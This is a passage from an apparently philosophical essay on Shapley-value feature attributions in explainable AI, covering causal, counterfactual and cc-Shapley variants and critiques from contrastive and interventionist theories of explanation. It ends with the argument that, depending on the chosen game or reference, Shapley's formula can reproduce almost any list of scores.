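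The same research group tested the property on artificial data, where the features associated with the target are known. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) traces the problem to *colliders*, variables with two or more causes. Blood pressure is a collider in the example because severity and age both influence it. Severity and age are independent, but among patients with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less ill. A model can use this dependence, and a method that examines features in combination will detect it.

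A newer result is more damaging to the methods than the one about suppressors, which models at least use. In *Feature salience* (2026), attributions for images depended mainly on structural properties of the image that were unrelated to the associations the models had learned. According to Haufe and colleagues, these included features that were absent from the training data.

However, the statistical association property can't be a general requirement on scores for features that interact. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the target is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so the property requires a score of zero for both, even though together they determine the target. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their illustration, the product of two coin tosses coded as 0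 and 1, doesn't quite work. The product is 1 half the time when the first coin is 1 and never when it is 0, so the first coin alone is associated with the product.

### Causal Shapley values

A falling barometer is associated with storms, so it can receive credit for them under the associational standard. People who want to know what to change need a different standard. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use the causal value function in *Causal Shapley Values*. They agree with Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that we should set features instead of observing them, but they reject the distinction between the program's inputs and the features in the world. Setting one feature may therefore change others before the program reads them.

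This lets them split each score into a *direct effect*, the change in the output when a feature takes its actual value and the others keep their distribution, and an *indirect effect*, the change in the output due to the resulting change in the other features. Marginal scores contain only direct effects.

The hiring model that requires both features shows the difference. If being male affects lifting ability and no third factor affects both, the male good lifter's causal scores are, as before, 0.078 for sex and 0.422 for lifting. The direct part of the score for sex is 0.05, which equals its marginal score. The other 0.028 is indirect. Being male raises the chance of being a good lifter from 0.5 to 0.556, and Shapley's formula counts half of that increase. The causal score for lifting is lower than its marginal score of 0.45 by the same amount.

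Heskes and colleagues compare the rules on a model that uses only the second of two correlated features, $f = \beta x_2$. Both features have an average of zero, and the expected value of the second given the first is $\alpha x_1$. They imagine four causal structures that would produce exactly the same data. The score for the unused feature $x_1$ is as follows:

| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
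|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $x_2$ influences $x_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| A hidden cause influences both | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

Only the causal scores differ between the structures. The conditional rule gives $x_1$ credit and the marginal rule gives it none, whether or not changing $x_1$ would change the prediction.

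Heskes and colleagues also tried the method on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores were nearly the same on the two days and depended almost entirely on temperature. The causal scores gave weight to both season and temperature and differed between the days. The asymmetric scores gave most of the weight to season. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal scores because people tend to explain events by comparing them with what is normal for the circumstances. They did not test whether users find these scores more helpful, and they call for studies that do.

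The method needs causal assumptions, though not a complete causal graph. For the rentals, it was enough to specify that the long-term trend comes before the season and the season before the weather, and which correlations come from hidden causes. In other fields, even these assumptions may be uncertain. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* (Bucur, 2025) describes a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions that had to consider three plausible causal graphs.

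Causal Shapley values don't satisfy the associational standard either. In the suppressor example, if age influences blood pressure, the causal scores are 2 for blood pressure and −1 for age. Setting age alone doesn't change the expected output, because blood pressure changes with it and the model subtracts the change. But once blood pressure has been set, age affects the output only through the subtraction.

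### From the population to the individual

Causal Shapley values average over everyone, even when we know more about the person being explained. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) illustrate this in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* with Alice, who had a flu shot but still caught the flu. In their invented population, 90% of people would catch the flu only without the shot, 1% would catch it either way, and 9% would never catch it. Only 10% get the shot. Conditional and causal Shapley values both give Alice's shot a score of 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.91) = −0.81, as if it had strongly protected her. But Alice must belong to the 1% who would catch the flu either way, so the shot made no difference to her.

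Lee and colleagues propose *counterfactual Shapley values*, which give the shot zero. For each group of features, they compare what happened to this person with what would have happened to the same person if those features had taken a randomly chosen person's values. Shapley's formula then divides the total among the features. They prove that the scores satisfy *causal admissibility*, which means that a feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation compatible with what we observed. They also prove that causes get nonzero scores, unless positive and negative effects cancel exactly, and that a cause counts for more if it is unusual.

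One experiment compared two classifiers trained on pictures of digits in which hue was strongly correlated with the digit. One classifier received the coloured pictures and the other received only grey versions. The two classifiers had identical conditional scores for hue. Their causal scores differed, but also gave hue nonzero scores for pictures of zeros, which were entirely white, so changing their hue would have made no difference. The counterfactual scores for those pictures were compatible with 0.

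This precision requires strong assumptions. Lee and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no variables, observational data alone provide no information about counterfactual Shapley values. A randomized trial may not be enough either, as a variation on their example shows. Suppose the shot causes the flu in the 1%, who would otherwise have stayed healthy, and protects 91% of people, while the other 8% never catch the flu. The infection rates with and without the shot are still 1% and 91%, so a trial would give the same results, but Alice's score would be 0.9 instead of 0. We could work out the original score only because the example stipulates that flu shots never cause the flu.

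### Observing one feature and setting the rest

Martin and Haufe combine the two standards. Their running example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. We would expect a reading of 149 from a diabetic who ate 60 grams, but also from a healthy person who ate 160. Once we know the reading, a large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, so conditional Shapley values give large breakfasts negative scores, as though they protected people from diabetes.

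In *causal context Shapley values*, or cc-Shapley, we observe the feature whose score we want but set all the others by intervention. The contribution of feature $X_j$ to the prediction of the target $Y$, given a group $S$ of other features, is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Setting the glucose level by intervention cuts its links with breakfast and diabetes, so glucose no longer makes the two dependent. Breakfast then scores zero, while glucose keeps its credit. Knowing about breakfast still helps, because it makes the glucose reading easier to interpret. For the patient in the suppressor example, blood pressure gets 1.25 and age gets 0. These scores sum to 1.25 although the target is 1 above its average, because cc-Shapley does not preserve additivity.

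Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley on simulated diabetes data in which a high body mass index raised the risk. Conditional Shapley values gave it a negative score, and cc-Shapley gave it a positive one. They also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. When one feature was mainly a collider, observing it often greatly changed the apparent importance of another feature, while setting its value left that importance nearly unchanged. In real protein data, one protein had a slight positive association with the target. The cc-Shapley scores preserved this association, but the conditional scores were mixed or negative.

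These results partly follow from how Martin and Haufe judge the scores, which is largely by whether they agree with each feature's individual association with the target. The method also needs the causal graph, assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others, and is currently impractical with many features. More importantly for the applicant, it scores features by their relation to the real outcome and leaves out the particular model, so two programs that use the same data in completely different ways would get the same scores.

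A high cc-Shapley score also does not show that a feature is a cause. In the example, lowering a patient's blood pressure would not affect the severity of the disease, because blood pressure is an effect of the disease. *Do-Shapley values*, which are computed by setting every feature through intervention, measure each feature's impact on the real outcome. In the example, they are zero for both blood pressure and age. Witter, Parafita and colleagues study these values in current work, *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*.

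### Learning effects from simulated worlds

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, also ask whether changing a feature would change the real outcome, but they try to answer without a causal graph. For each feature they estimate the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$$

where the features are in standard deviations from their averages, and then divide it by the standard deviation of the outcome. They trained a neural network on tables of data from simulated worlds, in which they could calculate the true effects. Given a new table, the network estimates the effects of all features at once. When the data are compatible with several causal structures, it in effect averages over them according to how common they were in training.

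On 500 new simulated worlds of each type, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects when relations were linear and the noise was not normally distributed, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. The correlations were 0.83 for FADO and 0.48 for SHAP when there were hidden common causes, and 0.79 and 0.52 for linear relations with normal noise. SHAP could still have described its models accurately. If season affects rentals only through temperature, a model that uses temperature gains little from also using season, so SHAP rightly gives season a low score even though changing the season would change rentals.

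The new worlds came from the same families as the training worlds, so tests on real data are more informative. Across 124 real randomized trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for that task. Flaxman and colleagues also added a column to the data from a marketing experiment, consisting of the outcome plus noise. Changing this column could not affect whether customers visited the website, so its true effect was zero. SHAP ranked the column first, and FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, while putting the effect of the marketing email at −0.01. The researchers recommend FADO for ranking features and separating causes from other features, not for estimating the size of effects. The marketing result suggests caution about using it to separate causes, too. FADO describes whole populations, so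 it cannot replace scores for a single prediction.

### Which system the explanation is about

Defenders of the causal view and of the marginal rule all appeal to interventions, yet their scores differ. Woodward's theory doesn't resolve this disagreement by itself, because his definition of an intervention refers to a variable $X$ and an outcome $Y$, and we can't apply it until we have specified both.

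For the patient with blood pressure 3 and age 2, there are at least three choices. Changing the recorded age to 0 raises the program's output from 1 to 3. If the patient's actual age were 0, blood pressure would be 1, and the output would still be 1. Neither change would affect the severity of the disease. These three what-if answers are all true, and they concern different systems:

| Scores | What someone sets | Outcome explained | Blood pressure | Age |
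|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Inputs to the program | Program's output | 3 | −2 |
| Causal Shapley | Features in the world | Program's output | 2 | −1 |
| do-Shapley | Features in the world | Severity of the disease | 0 | 0 |

Flaxman and colleagues object that marginal averages equal the results of interventions only if no feature influences another. They are right about features in the world, but the columns a program reads always meet this condition, because changing the number in one column leaves the others unchanged. Watson's advice to use the marginal rule for auditing a model and the causal rule for planning reflects much the same distinction, since auditors study the program and planners study the world.

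Even after we name the system, we may have to say what kind of change we mean. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who defended the marginal rule for program inputs, make this point about causes in the world in a later paper with two colleagues, *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021). In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which then delays train C. Suppose A is 10 minutes late, B adds 5 minutes of its own, and C leaves 15 minutes late. If B had arrived on time, C would have left on time. If B had only passed on the delay it inherited, C would have been 10 minutes late. We can therefore attribute either 15 or 5 minutes of C's delay to B, and each figure is correct for a different change.

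If the man whom the moving company recommended wants to know how the program used his data, the scores for the model that requires both features are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. If he wants to know how being male helped him, including through his strength, the scores are 0.078 for sex and 0.422 for lifting. The conditional scores of 0.028 and 0.472 do not describe interventions on either system, because learning to lift cannot change an applicant's sex.

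## The view that attribution scores do not explain on either theory

Several critics deny that any list of scores explains a prediction. Defenders of the marginal, conditional and causal rules all assume that some list does, though they disagree about which. In the critics' view, the man whom the moving company recommended still has no explanation after learning that sex scored 0.05 and lifting 0.45, even if he knows exactly how the program computed the numbers. Critics who start from contrastive theory object that nobody would ask the question behind the scores. Those who start from Woodward's theory object that he can't learn from the scores what would have happened if his inputs had been different.

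### Foils that nobody expected

Kumar and colleagues cite work by the AI researcher Tim Miller and others that suggests people ask for explanations when an outcome surprises them. The foil is then the outcome they expected. When the average output is the reference, Shapley scores answer the question "why $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$?". Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no possible case with the average output, so nobody who understands the situation would have expected it.

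The hiring model that recommends every man has this problem. Its output is always 1 or 0, but its average output is 0.9. An applicant might wonder why he got a 1 rather than a 0, but he would hardly wonder why he got a 1 rather than a 0.9.

The best reply uses Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1, which shows that the marginal score of 0.10 for "male" is an average of comparisons with individual applicants. The man's sex gets a score of 1 when he is compared with any of the women, who make up 10% of the pool, and 0 when he is compared with any of the other men. "Why did the model recommend him and not her?" is an ordinary contrastive question, and "because he is male" is a good answer. So the score summarizes sensible contrasts. But it would also be 0.10 if every comparison had given 0.10, and an applicant who wants to know why he did better than a rejected woman would learn more from the 1.

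### Many contrasts in one number

Even with a single reference, Shapley's formula still averages over the groups of features that a feature can join. Kumar and colleagues treat each addition of the feature to a group as a separate contrast between the output with the feature and the output without it. They doubt that an average over all these contrasts is a sensible summary, because people who explain things to each other select a few contrasts and ignore the rest.

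In the model that requires both features, comparing the male good lifter with a woman who is not a good lifter gives each feature a score of ½. Changing only his sex would lower the output by 1, but it would make no difference if he already lacked the lifting ability. The ½ is the average of these two effects, and no change to his inputs would lower the output by ½. Sarpong and Commey describe marginal Shapley values as showing how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. In this model, forcing either feature alone to its baseline would lower the output by 1, so their description fails when features interact.

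Kumar and colleagues also borrow an example about beetles from Miller. In one species, certain temperatures make the wings grow unusually long if the beetle carries either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary for the long wings, but neither mutation is, because either one is enough at that temperature. When people are asked why one beetle has long wings and another does not, they prefer to cite the temperature, even if they know which mutation was at work. If a beetle with both mutations is compared with one that has neither and lived at a normal temperature, Shapley's formula gives ⅔ to the temperature and ⅙ to each mutation. Kumar and colleagues consider any such split at odds with how people explain.

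A better choice of reference gives the answer people prefer. If the other beetle has the same mutations but lived at a normal temperature, the temperature scores 1 and the mutations score 0. But if the other beetle lived at the same temperature and has neither mutation, each mutation scores ½, although removing only one would have changed nothing. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists it among the cases in which SHAP gives equal or incorrect scores, and proposes a causal score that handles it by holding some variables fixed while changing others. This score still averages over many alternative values, so it doesn't meet the demand for selected contrasts.

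### A positive score and a wrong inference

People often want an explanation so that they can get a better result next time. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single feature,

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, the highest possible. The average of $(x-1)^2$ is 2, so the average output is 0 and the feature scores 2. This person sees a large positive score, knows that 1 is above the average value of $x$, and may conclude that raising $x$ further would raise the output. In fact it would lower the output. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.

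A defender can reply that the score never implied anything about $x = 2$. Measured against the single reference $x = 0$, the feature scores 1, which correctly answers a definite what-if question, since the output would have been 1 instead of 2 if $x$ had been 0. The score of 2, measured against the average output, is harder to defend, because giving the person the average value of $x$ would lower the output by 1, not by 2. More strangely, the feature scores zero for someone with $x \approx 2.41$, whose output of 0 equals the average, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

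Even on this defence, the critics are partly right. To find out what would happen at $x = 2$, the person needs the formula, or at least its shape near $x = 1$, and the score doesn't provide either.

### Scores without a generalization

Buijsman (2022) argues in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* that scores do not explain because they lack this formula. In his adaptation of Woodward's conditions to machine learning, an explanation must contain a generalization that gives the model's output, within a chosen margin of error, for the actual input and for at least one changed input with a different output.

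Buijsman defends the requirement with the example of a baseball that breaks a window. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain the damage, but only because we infer the rule that glass breaks above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a much larger mass, the window would not have broken" can be just as true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first. But it explains very little to someone who doesn't know the law of gravitation. Similarly odd counterfactuals hold for models. Buijsman cites a classifier that labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

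Saliency maps fail his test. They show which pixels matter to the output, but not why or what the model would do with other pixels. Buijsman draws the same conclusion about feature importance measures, but insists that such tools are useful. If a map shows that a program for detecting tanks relies on the sky, its developers know that something is wrong without needing a full explanation. A map can also suggest a generalization, though the person looking at it has to work that out. For example, a classifier for the tench, a fish that anglers prize, may rely on fingers because the training photographs nearly always show someone holding the fish.

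The test may be too strict in places. LORE might report that a bank refuses a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and separately that it would grant the loan for an income above 900. Buijsman says this nearly qualifies as an explanation but falls short, because no single rule covers both the refusal and the approval and the user doesn't learn what happens between 800 and 900. Yet he accepts sets of rules as explanations when a program extracts them from a whole model, so it is hard to see why two rules together shouldn't count here. He also complains that SHAP does not let users specify a contrast class, but this overlooks Merrick and Taly's procedure, in which users first choose the references.

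A list of scores falls further short than LORE does. The obvious way to turn the marginal scores for the men-only model into a generalization is "start at 0.9 and add 0.10 if the applicant is male". This gives the correct output of 1 for a man, but it gives 0.9 for a woman, for whom the model outputs 0. With a single reference, additivity guarantees one correct what-if answer, namely that the output would have been $f(r)$ if every feature had taken its value from $r$. But any other way of dividing the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ among the features gives the same answer, so the individual scores contribute nothing to it.

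The strongest defence is to pair the scores with a stated rule. The patient in the earlier example had marginal scores of 3 for blood pressure and −2 for age. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can divide each score by the feature's distance from its average to get the coefficients, 1 and −1, and then correctly calculate the output for other inputs. Together, the scores, the inputs, the averages and the statement that the model is linear meet Woodward's conditions. The method fails for a patient of exactly average age, because the age score is then zero whatever the coefficient is, and no similar method works for nonlinear models in general.

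Naming the value function, as Sarpong and Commey recommend, provides a weaker kind of rule, which specifies how the scores were calculated but not how the output depends on the inputs. At the other extreme, we could pair the scores with the complete model, which covers every possible input. The model alone would then provide the explanation, and a poor one if it is a huge table of inputs and outputs. Buijsman prefers generalizations in more abstract terms. "The picture is mostly yellow" explains the label "banana" better than a list of yellow pixels does, because it probably also covers pictures in which other pixels are yellow.

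### Counterfactual instances and local equations

The same requirement counts against counterfactual instances, a popular alternative to attribution scores. A *counterfactual instance* is an input close to the actual one for which the model gives the result the person wanted. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, imagine a Mr Jones, who is 45, has a degree and earns $32,000. His bank turns down his loan application, and he learns that it would have accepted him with an income of $35,000. He still doesn't know whether the model ignores his income until it reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and d'Avila Garcez ask us to imagine physicists who list such instances and never look for the equation behind them.

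White and d'Avila Garcez want an explanation to contain both an approximately true equation and counterfactual instances that the equation supports. LIME supplies an equation but no counterfactual instances. Their own method, CLEAR, provides both and reports the equation's errors. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised the network's output to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, so a user can see that the equation is roughly right for this change. One version of SHAP also fits a regression, but White and d'Avila Garcez point out that its coefficients are Shapley values, which do not directly give the effect of changing a feature.

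This shows that a list of numbers can be an explanation if the numbers are coefficients in an equation that is accurate enough. Such an equation can be complex, because it may need interaction terms, exponents and logistic functions. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest giving the full equation to data scientists and telling bank customers only which features mattered most, though by White and d'Avila Garcez's own standard that is not a complete explanation.

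Some philosophers think that even an equation is not enough. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that a scientific explanation has to be true, whereas a simple model that imitates a neural network is always false of it somewhere. He proposes to speak instead of understanding, judged by how successfully people use the system. Woodward requires only approximate truth, so this argument does not count against an equation whose errors are small and known. Páez adds that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This shows only that the data do not determine the weights, which the engineers who run the network can read from a file. *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* finds both Buijsman's account and a related one by Watson and Luciano Floridi inadequate for answering why-questions.

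### Knowing some of the causes

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, accepts that an explanation in Woodward's sense needs a generalization, but asks only for *causal understanding*. This means correctly identifying the inputs that caused the model to return one output rather than another. This understanding comes in degrees, since a person may know some or all of the causes.

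Lists of counterfactual instances pass the first part of this test. In Baron's example, a loan applicant named Sara learns that the model would have accepted her if she had earned $4,000 more, saved $4,000 more, or been six years younger. All three features are causes, because changing any one of them while the others stay fixed reverses the decision. If an instance changes several features at once, Baron calls each of them *part of a cause*. But the lists can omit causes, because they include only the nearest instances. A dishonest bank could define distance so that any change to race counts as larger than any change to income or debt. Race would then never appear on the list, even if it were a cause.

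Baron's definition of a part of a cause is too broad. In the men-only hiring model, changing sex and lifting together reverses the recommendation, so lifting would count as part of a cause even though the model does not use it. The definition would avoid this if it also required that no smaller group of changes reverses the recommendation.

Baron does not apply the test to attribution scores, but the results are easy to work out. A nonzero marginal score shows that the feature makes a difference to the output for at least some mixture of the person's values and the reference's, because an irrelevant feature always scores zero. So marginal scores can give partial causal understanding, but they don't guarantee complete understanding. For example, the feature in $2 - (x-1)^2$ scores zero at $x \approx 2.41$ although it is the only cause. Conditional scores fail the first part of the test because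 proxies can also get nonzero scores.

Baron recommends giving people two lists, one of all the causes and parts of causes and another of changes they could realistically make. Compiling the first list requires testing a huge number of combinations of inputs, and Baron leaves open whether a computer could do this in practice.

### Whether inputs cause outputs at all

The last three sections presuppose that changing a model's input is an intervention on a cause. Buijsman doubts this in a later chapter, *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. A trained model is a mathematical function, and the number 9 does not cause its square root to be 3. Computers that run the model do contain causal processes, but a computer can malfunction and return something other than what the program specifies. Buijsman therefore concludes that the program is an abstract object, distinct from anything that happens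 on a particular machine.

If this objection succeeded, it would remove the basis for both Buijsman's earlier demand for a causal generalization and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's argument for the marginal rule, which starts from the claim that a program's inputs cause its output.

Buijsman replies that explanation needs dependence, and that causation is only one kind of dependence. If the input had been different, the output would have been different, and we can establish this by evaluating the function or running the program. He finds that a change to a model's input meets each of Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we delete the word "cause" from them.

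The direction of the dependence is a harder problem. A thrown stone explains a broken window, but not the reverse. Equations have no such direction. If a model doubles its input, then an input of 3 would have meant an output of 6, and an output of 6 would have meant an input of 3. Some philosophers reply that many inputs can usually produce the same output, so there is no definite answer to what the input would have been. Buijsman rejects this because programs routinely find a definite answer by searching for the nearest input that gives a desired output. He relies instead on the order in which a computer has to carry out the instructions. The computer reads the input before it calculates the output, and overwriting the output during a run does not change the input.

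This reply is adequate for feature attributions. Someone whose loan application is rejected is asking about one run of a program on the bank's computer, and in that run the stored inputs caused the result. The same answers about what would happen if the inputs were different are also true of the abstract function, without describing its inputs as causes.

### Dividing the work of interacting causes

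The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised an older objection to dividing an outcome among its causes at all. He was criticizing claims about how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argues that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of a single event is due to each. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he argues, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd.

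Geneticists had avoided the problem by asking instead how much of a person's deviation from the population average was due to a deviation in genes and how much to one in environment. Lewontin objects that the answers depend on who is in the population. Suppose one kind of plant grows taller in the cold and another in the heat, and their average heights over the full range of temperatures are the same. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the difference between the two kinds will look like a strong effect of genes.

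The shares are also a poor guide to action. A trait can have a heritability of 1, meaning that genes account for all the variation in it, and still change completely when the environment does. Lewontin notes that inborn disorders of metabolism would otherwise be incurable. He thinks geneticists should study the *norm of reaction*, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. Such a table is the kind of generalization Buijsman wants.

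Shapley methods change the question in the same way when they divide the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output. Lewontin's complaint that the result depends on the population therefore applies to the hiring model that requires both features, where lifting scores nine times as much as sex only because most applicants are men. A pluralist can reply that the scores are meant to compare an applicant with this pool. That reply doesn't address Lewontin's other objection, which is to dividing credit for a wall between the person who lays the bricks and the person who mixes the mortar.

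Kumar and colleagues give a mathematical counterpart to the wall example. Suppose a model multiplies several independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero unless all the features are known, so only the last one revealed changes it, and every feature gets the same score. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.2, for example, the output is 2 and each feature scores ⅔. But raising the first input by 1 would add 0.2 to the output, while raising the second by 1 would add 2 and raising the third by 1 would add 10.

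Kumar and colleagues compare Shapley scores with a crude rule that gives irrelevant features zero and divides the total equally among the others. Only Shapley's condition about combinations of games excludes this rule, and game theorists regard that condition as mathematically convenient but harder to justify than the others. Nobody would use the crude rule to explain a linear model, and Kumar and colleagues consider Shapley scores just as uninformative for a product.

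Equal scores reflect one symmetry, since setting any of the three inputs to its average would reduce the output to zero. Equal shares also make sense for Shapley's original purpose. The bricklayer and the mortar mixer may have to split their pay even if there is no fact about who built how much of the wall. But a fair split of wages doesn't measure what each of them did, and an explanation is supposed to be factual.

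The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), distinguishes the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of which made more difference. The first question has an answer only when the causes combine in a suitable way, as forces do in Newtonian mechanics, but the second may have one even when they don't. Northcott agrees with Lewontin that the geneticists' statistical method is the wrong way to measure causal strength, but holds that a better measure is available.

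For attributions, the most direct reply is to report the interaction as a whole, without dividing it among the features. The hiring model that requires both features would then get a separate entry of 0.1 for sex and lifting together, and the product of three features would get a single joint entry of 2. These entries still depend on the reference. The male good lifter's whole advantage comes from the interaction when he is compared with a woman who can't lift, but from lifting alone when he is compared with a man who can't lift.

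*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) partly addresses Lewontin's objection. In its example, a loan applicant has no checking account and a poor credit history. The gain from fixing both exceeds the sum of the gains from fixing each alone, and the method puts the excess into a separate "pot". It then divides the pot between the two features according to how the model behaves between the baseline and the new input, so the objection applies again. Leaving every pot undivided would avoid this, but ten features can have 1,013 interactions, and someone would have to decide which of them to show the applicant.

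## Whether any attribution can be made correct by choosing the contrast

Pluralists defend a list of scores by naming a question that it answers. This defence is useful only if it rules out some lists. If an explainer can find a question to fit any list, a bank could send a rejected applicant whichever list it liked and truthfully call it correct. Philosophers raised the same worry about van Fraassen's theory of explanation in the 1980s, and their argument applies to attributions almost step by step.

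### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon (1997, first published 1987) object in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that he puts no limit on the relevance relation, and conclude that on his theory "almost anything can explain almost anything".

Kitcher shows in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* that any true statement A can be made the answer to "why B?" for any true B. The contrast class contains only B and its negation, and the relevance relation consists of a single link, from A to the topic B and that contrast class. All the presuppositions of the question then hold, because B is true, its only foil is false, and A is both true and relevant. A is also the only direct answer. "The Rhine flows into the North Sea" would therefore explain why the moving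 company recommended the male good lifter.

In an example from Kitcher and Salmon, an astrologer might ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day of that year. On van Fraassen's account, if the relevance relation is astral influence, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets can count as the answer. Any historian could ask about the same contrast, so the problem lies entirely in the relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the astrologer's question, and that van Fraassen has no grounds for doing so.

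Kitcher and Salmon accept van Fraassen's theory as an account of how context shapes questions, but deny that context alone determines what counts as an explanation. Kitcher discusses van Fraassen's story of the Chevalier's tower, in which the housemaid's account is meant to supply a context where the length of a shadow explains the height of the tower. Kitcher replies that the shadow helps only because it tells us what the builder intended. The original puzzle was why we can't explain the height from the shadow, the sun's elevation and the laws of optics alone, and the story doesn't solve it. In Kitcher's view, the central task of a theory of explanation is to say which relevance relations are genuine.

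### How van Fraassen's defenders reply

Van Fraassen did write that no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, argue that Kitcher and Salmon read this only as a standard for judging answers, and that it also limits which questions deserve an answer. Since astrology is not an accepted science, van Fraassen would reject the Kennedy question as well as the answer. Richardson (1995), in *Explanation*, gives the same defence, and Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, takes it up. On this defence, the relevance relation has to come from the theories that the people in the conversation share, which excludes what Richardson calls "silly relations" like the one in Kitcher's construction.

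Lloyd and Anderson illustrate the limit with a study in which one member of a group developed lung cancer. Bill asks why this person did rather than another member, and he wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane, who accepts the medical evidence, replies that the person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. If he got this belief from his tarot card reader, he has no right to reject the question and can at most admit that he doesn't know the answer. He could reject it only if he justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant.

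They add that believing in objective relevance relations would change nothing in practice, because Kitcher and Salmon can find out which relations are objective only by consulting the best available science, which van Fraassen also consults. Cani concludes that scientists, not philosophers, should decide what is relevant. He also accepts that astral influence would be a proper relevance relation in a community with an accepted astrological theory.

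That last step is hard to accept. Members of such a community might reasonably cite the stars, but the stars would still have made no difference to which day Kennedy died. Woodward's theory directly implies this, because what would happen under an intervention doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Both sides agree, though, that there has to be a limit and that the questioner can't make it up.

Even this limit leaves a lot of freedom. Van Fraassen notes that the Irish elk might have survived if it had been very slightly faster, or if the contact area of its hooves had been a little different. These factors are scientifically relevant, but biologists explain the extinction by the elk's huge antlers. Someone could talk about the hooves instead without saying anything false. An explainer who can choose the reference for a feature attribution has the same kind of freedom.

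### Building the game from the scores

Kitcher's construction has an exact counterpart in Shapley's theory. Write down any numbers you like, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, and define a game in which a group of features earns the sum of its members' numbers:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

For any list of scores $\phi_i$, there is a game in which each feature $i$ adds $\phi_i$ to any group it joins. The weights in Shapley's formula sum to 1, so the Shapley value of feature $i$ in this game is $\phi_i$. Any list of scores is therefore the list of Shapley values for some game.

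The hiring model recommends every man and nobody else. Suppose someone claims that the scores for the man who lifts well are −7 for sex and 7.1 for lifting. They add up to 0.1, as they should if the reference is the whole applicant pool. They also satisfy all of Shapley's conditions for the game in which sex alone has a value of −7, lifting alone has a value of 7.1, and both together have a value of 0.1.

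Shapley's uniqueness theorem assigns one list of scores to each game but doesn't determine which game to use, so it doesn't help. In the proof, as Sarpong and Commey record, every game is a combination of simple games, the conditions determine the scores in each simple game, and linearity extends the result to all games. Linearity also gives a manipulator many games to choose from. In a game where each of two features earns 1 alone but they earn 0 together, both get a Shapley value of zero. We can add any multiple of this game to the one above without changing the scores, so infinitely many games produce −7 and 7.1.

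The obvious reply is that $v$ has to come from the model. The construction took the numbers −7 and 7.1 as input and did not use the hiring program, just as Kitcher's relevance relation had A written into it. Marginal, conditional and causal value functions avoid this defect, since each is a general rule that turns a model and an input into a game without using the scores. Like van Fraassen's requirement of scientific relevance, the requirement that $v$ come from the model excludes the most contrived cases. But each rule still needs a reference or a population that someone has to choose.

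### Choosing the reference to suit the scores

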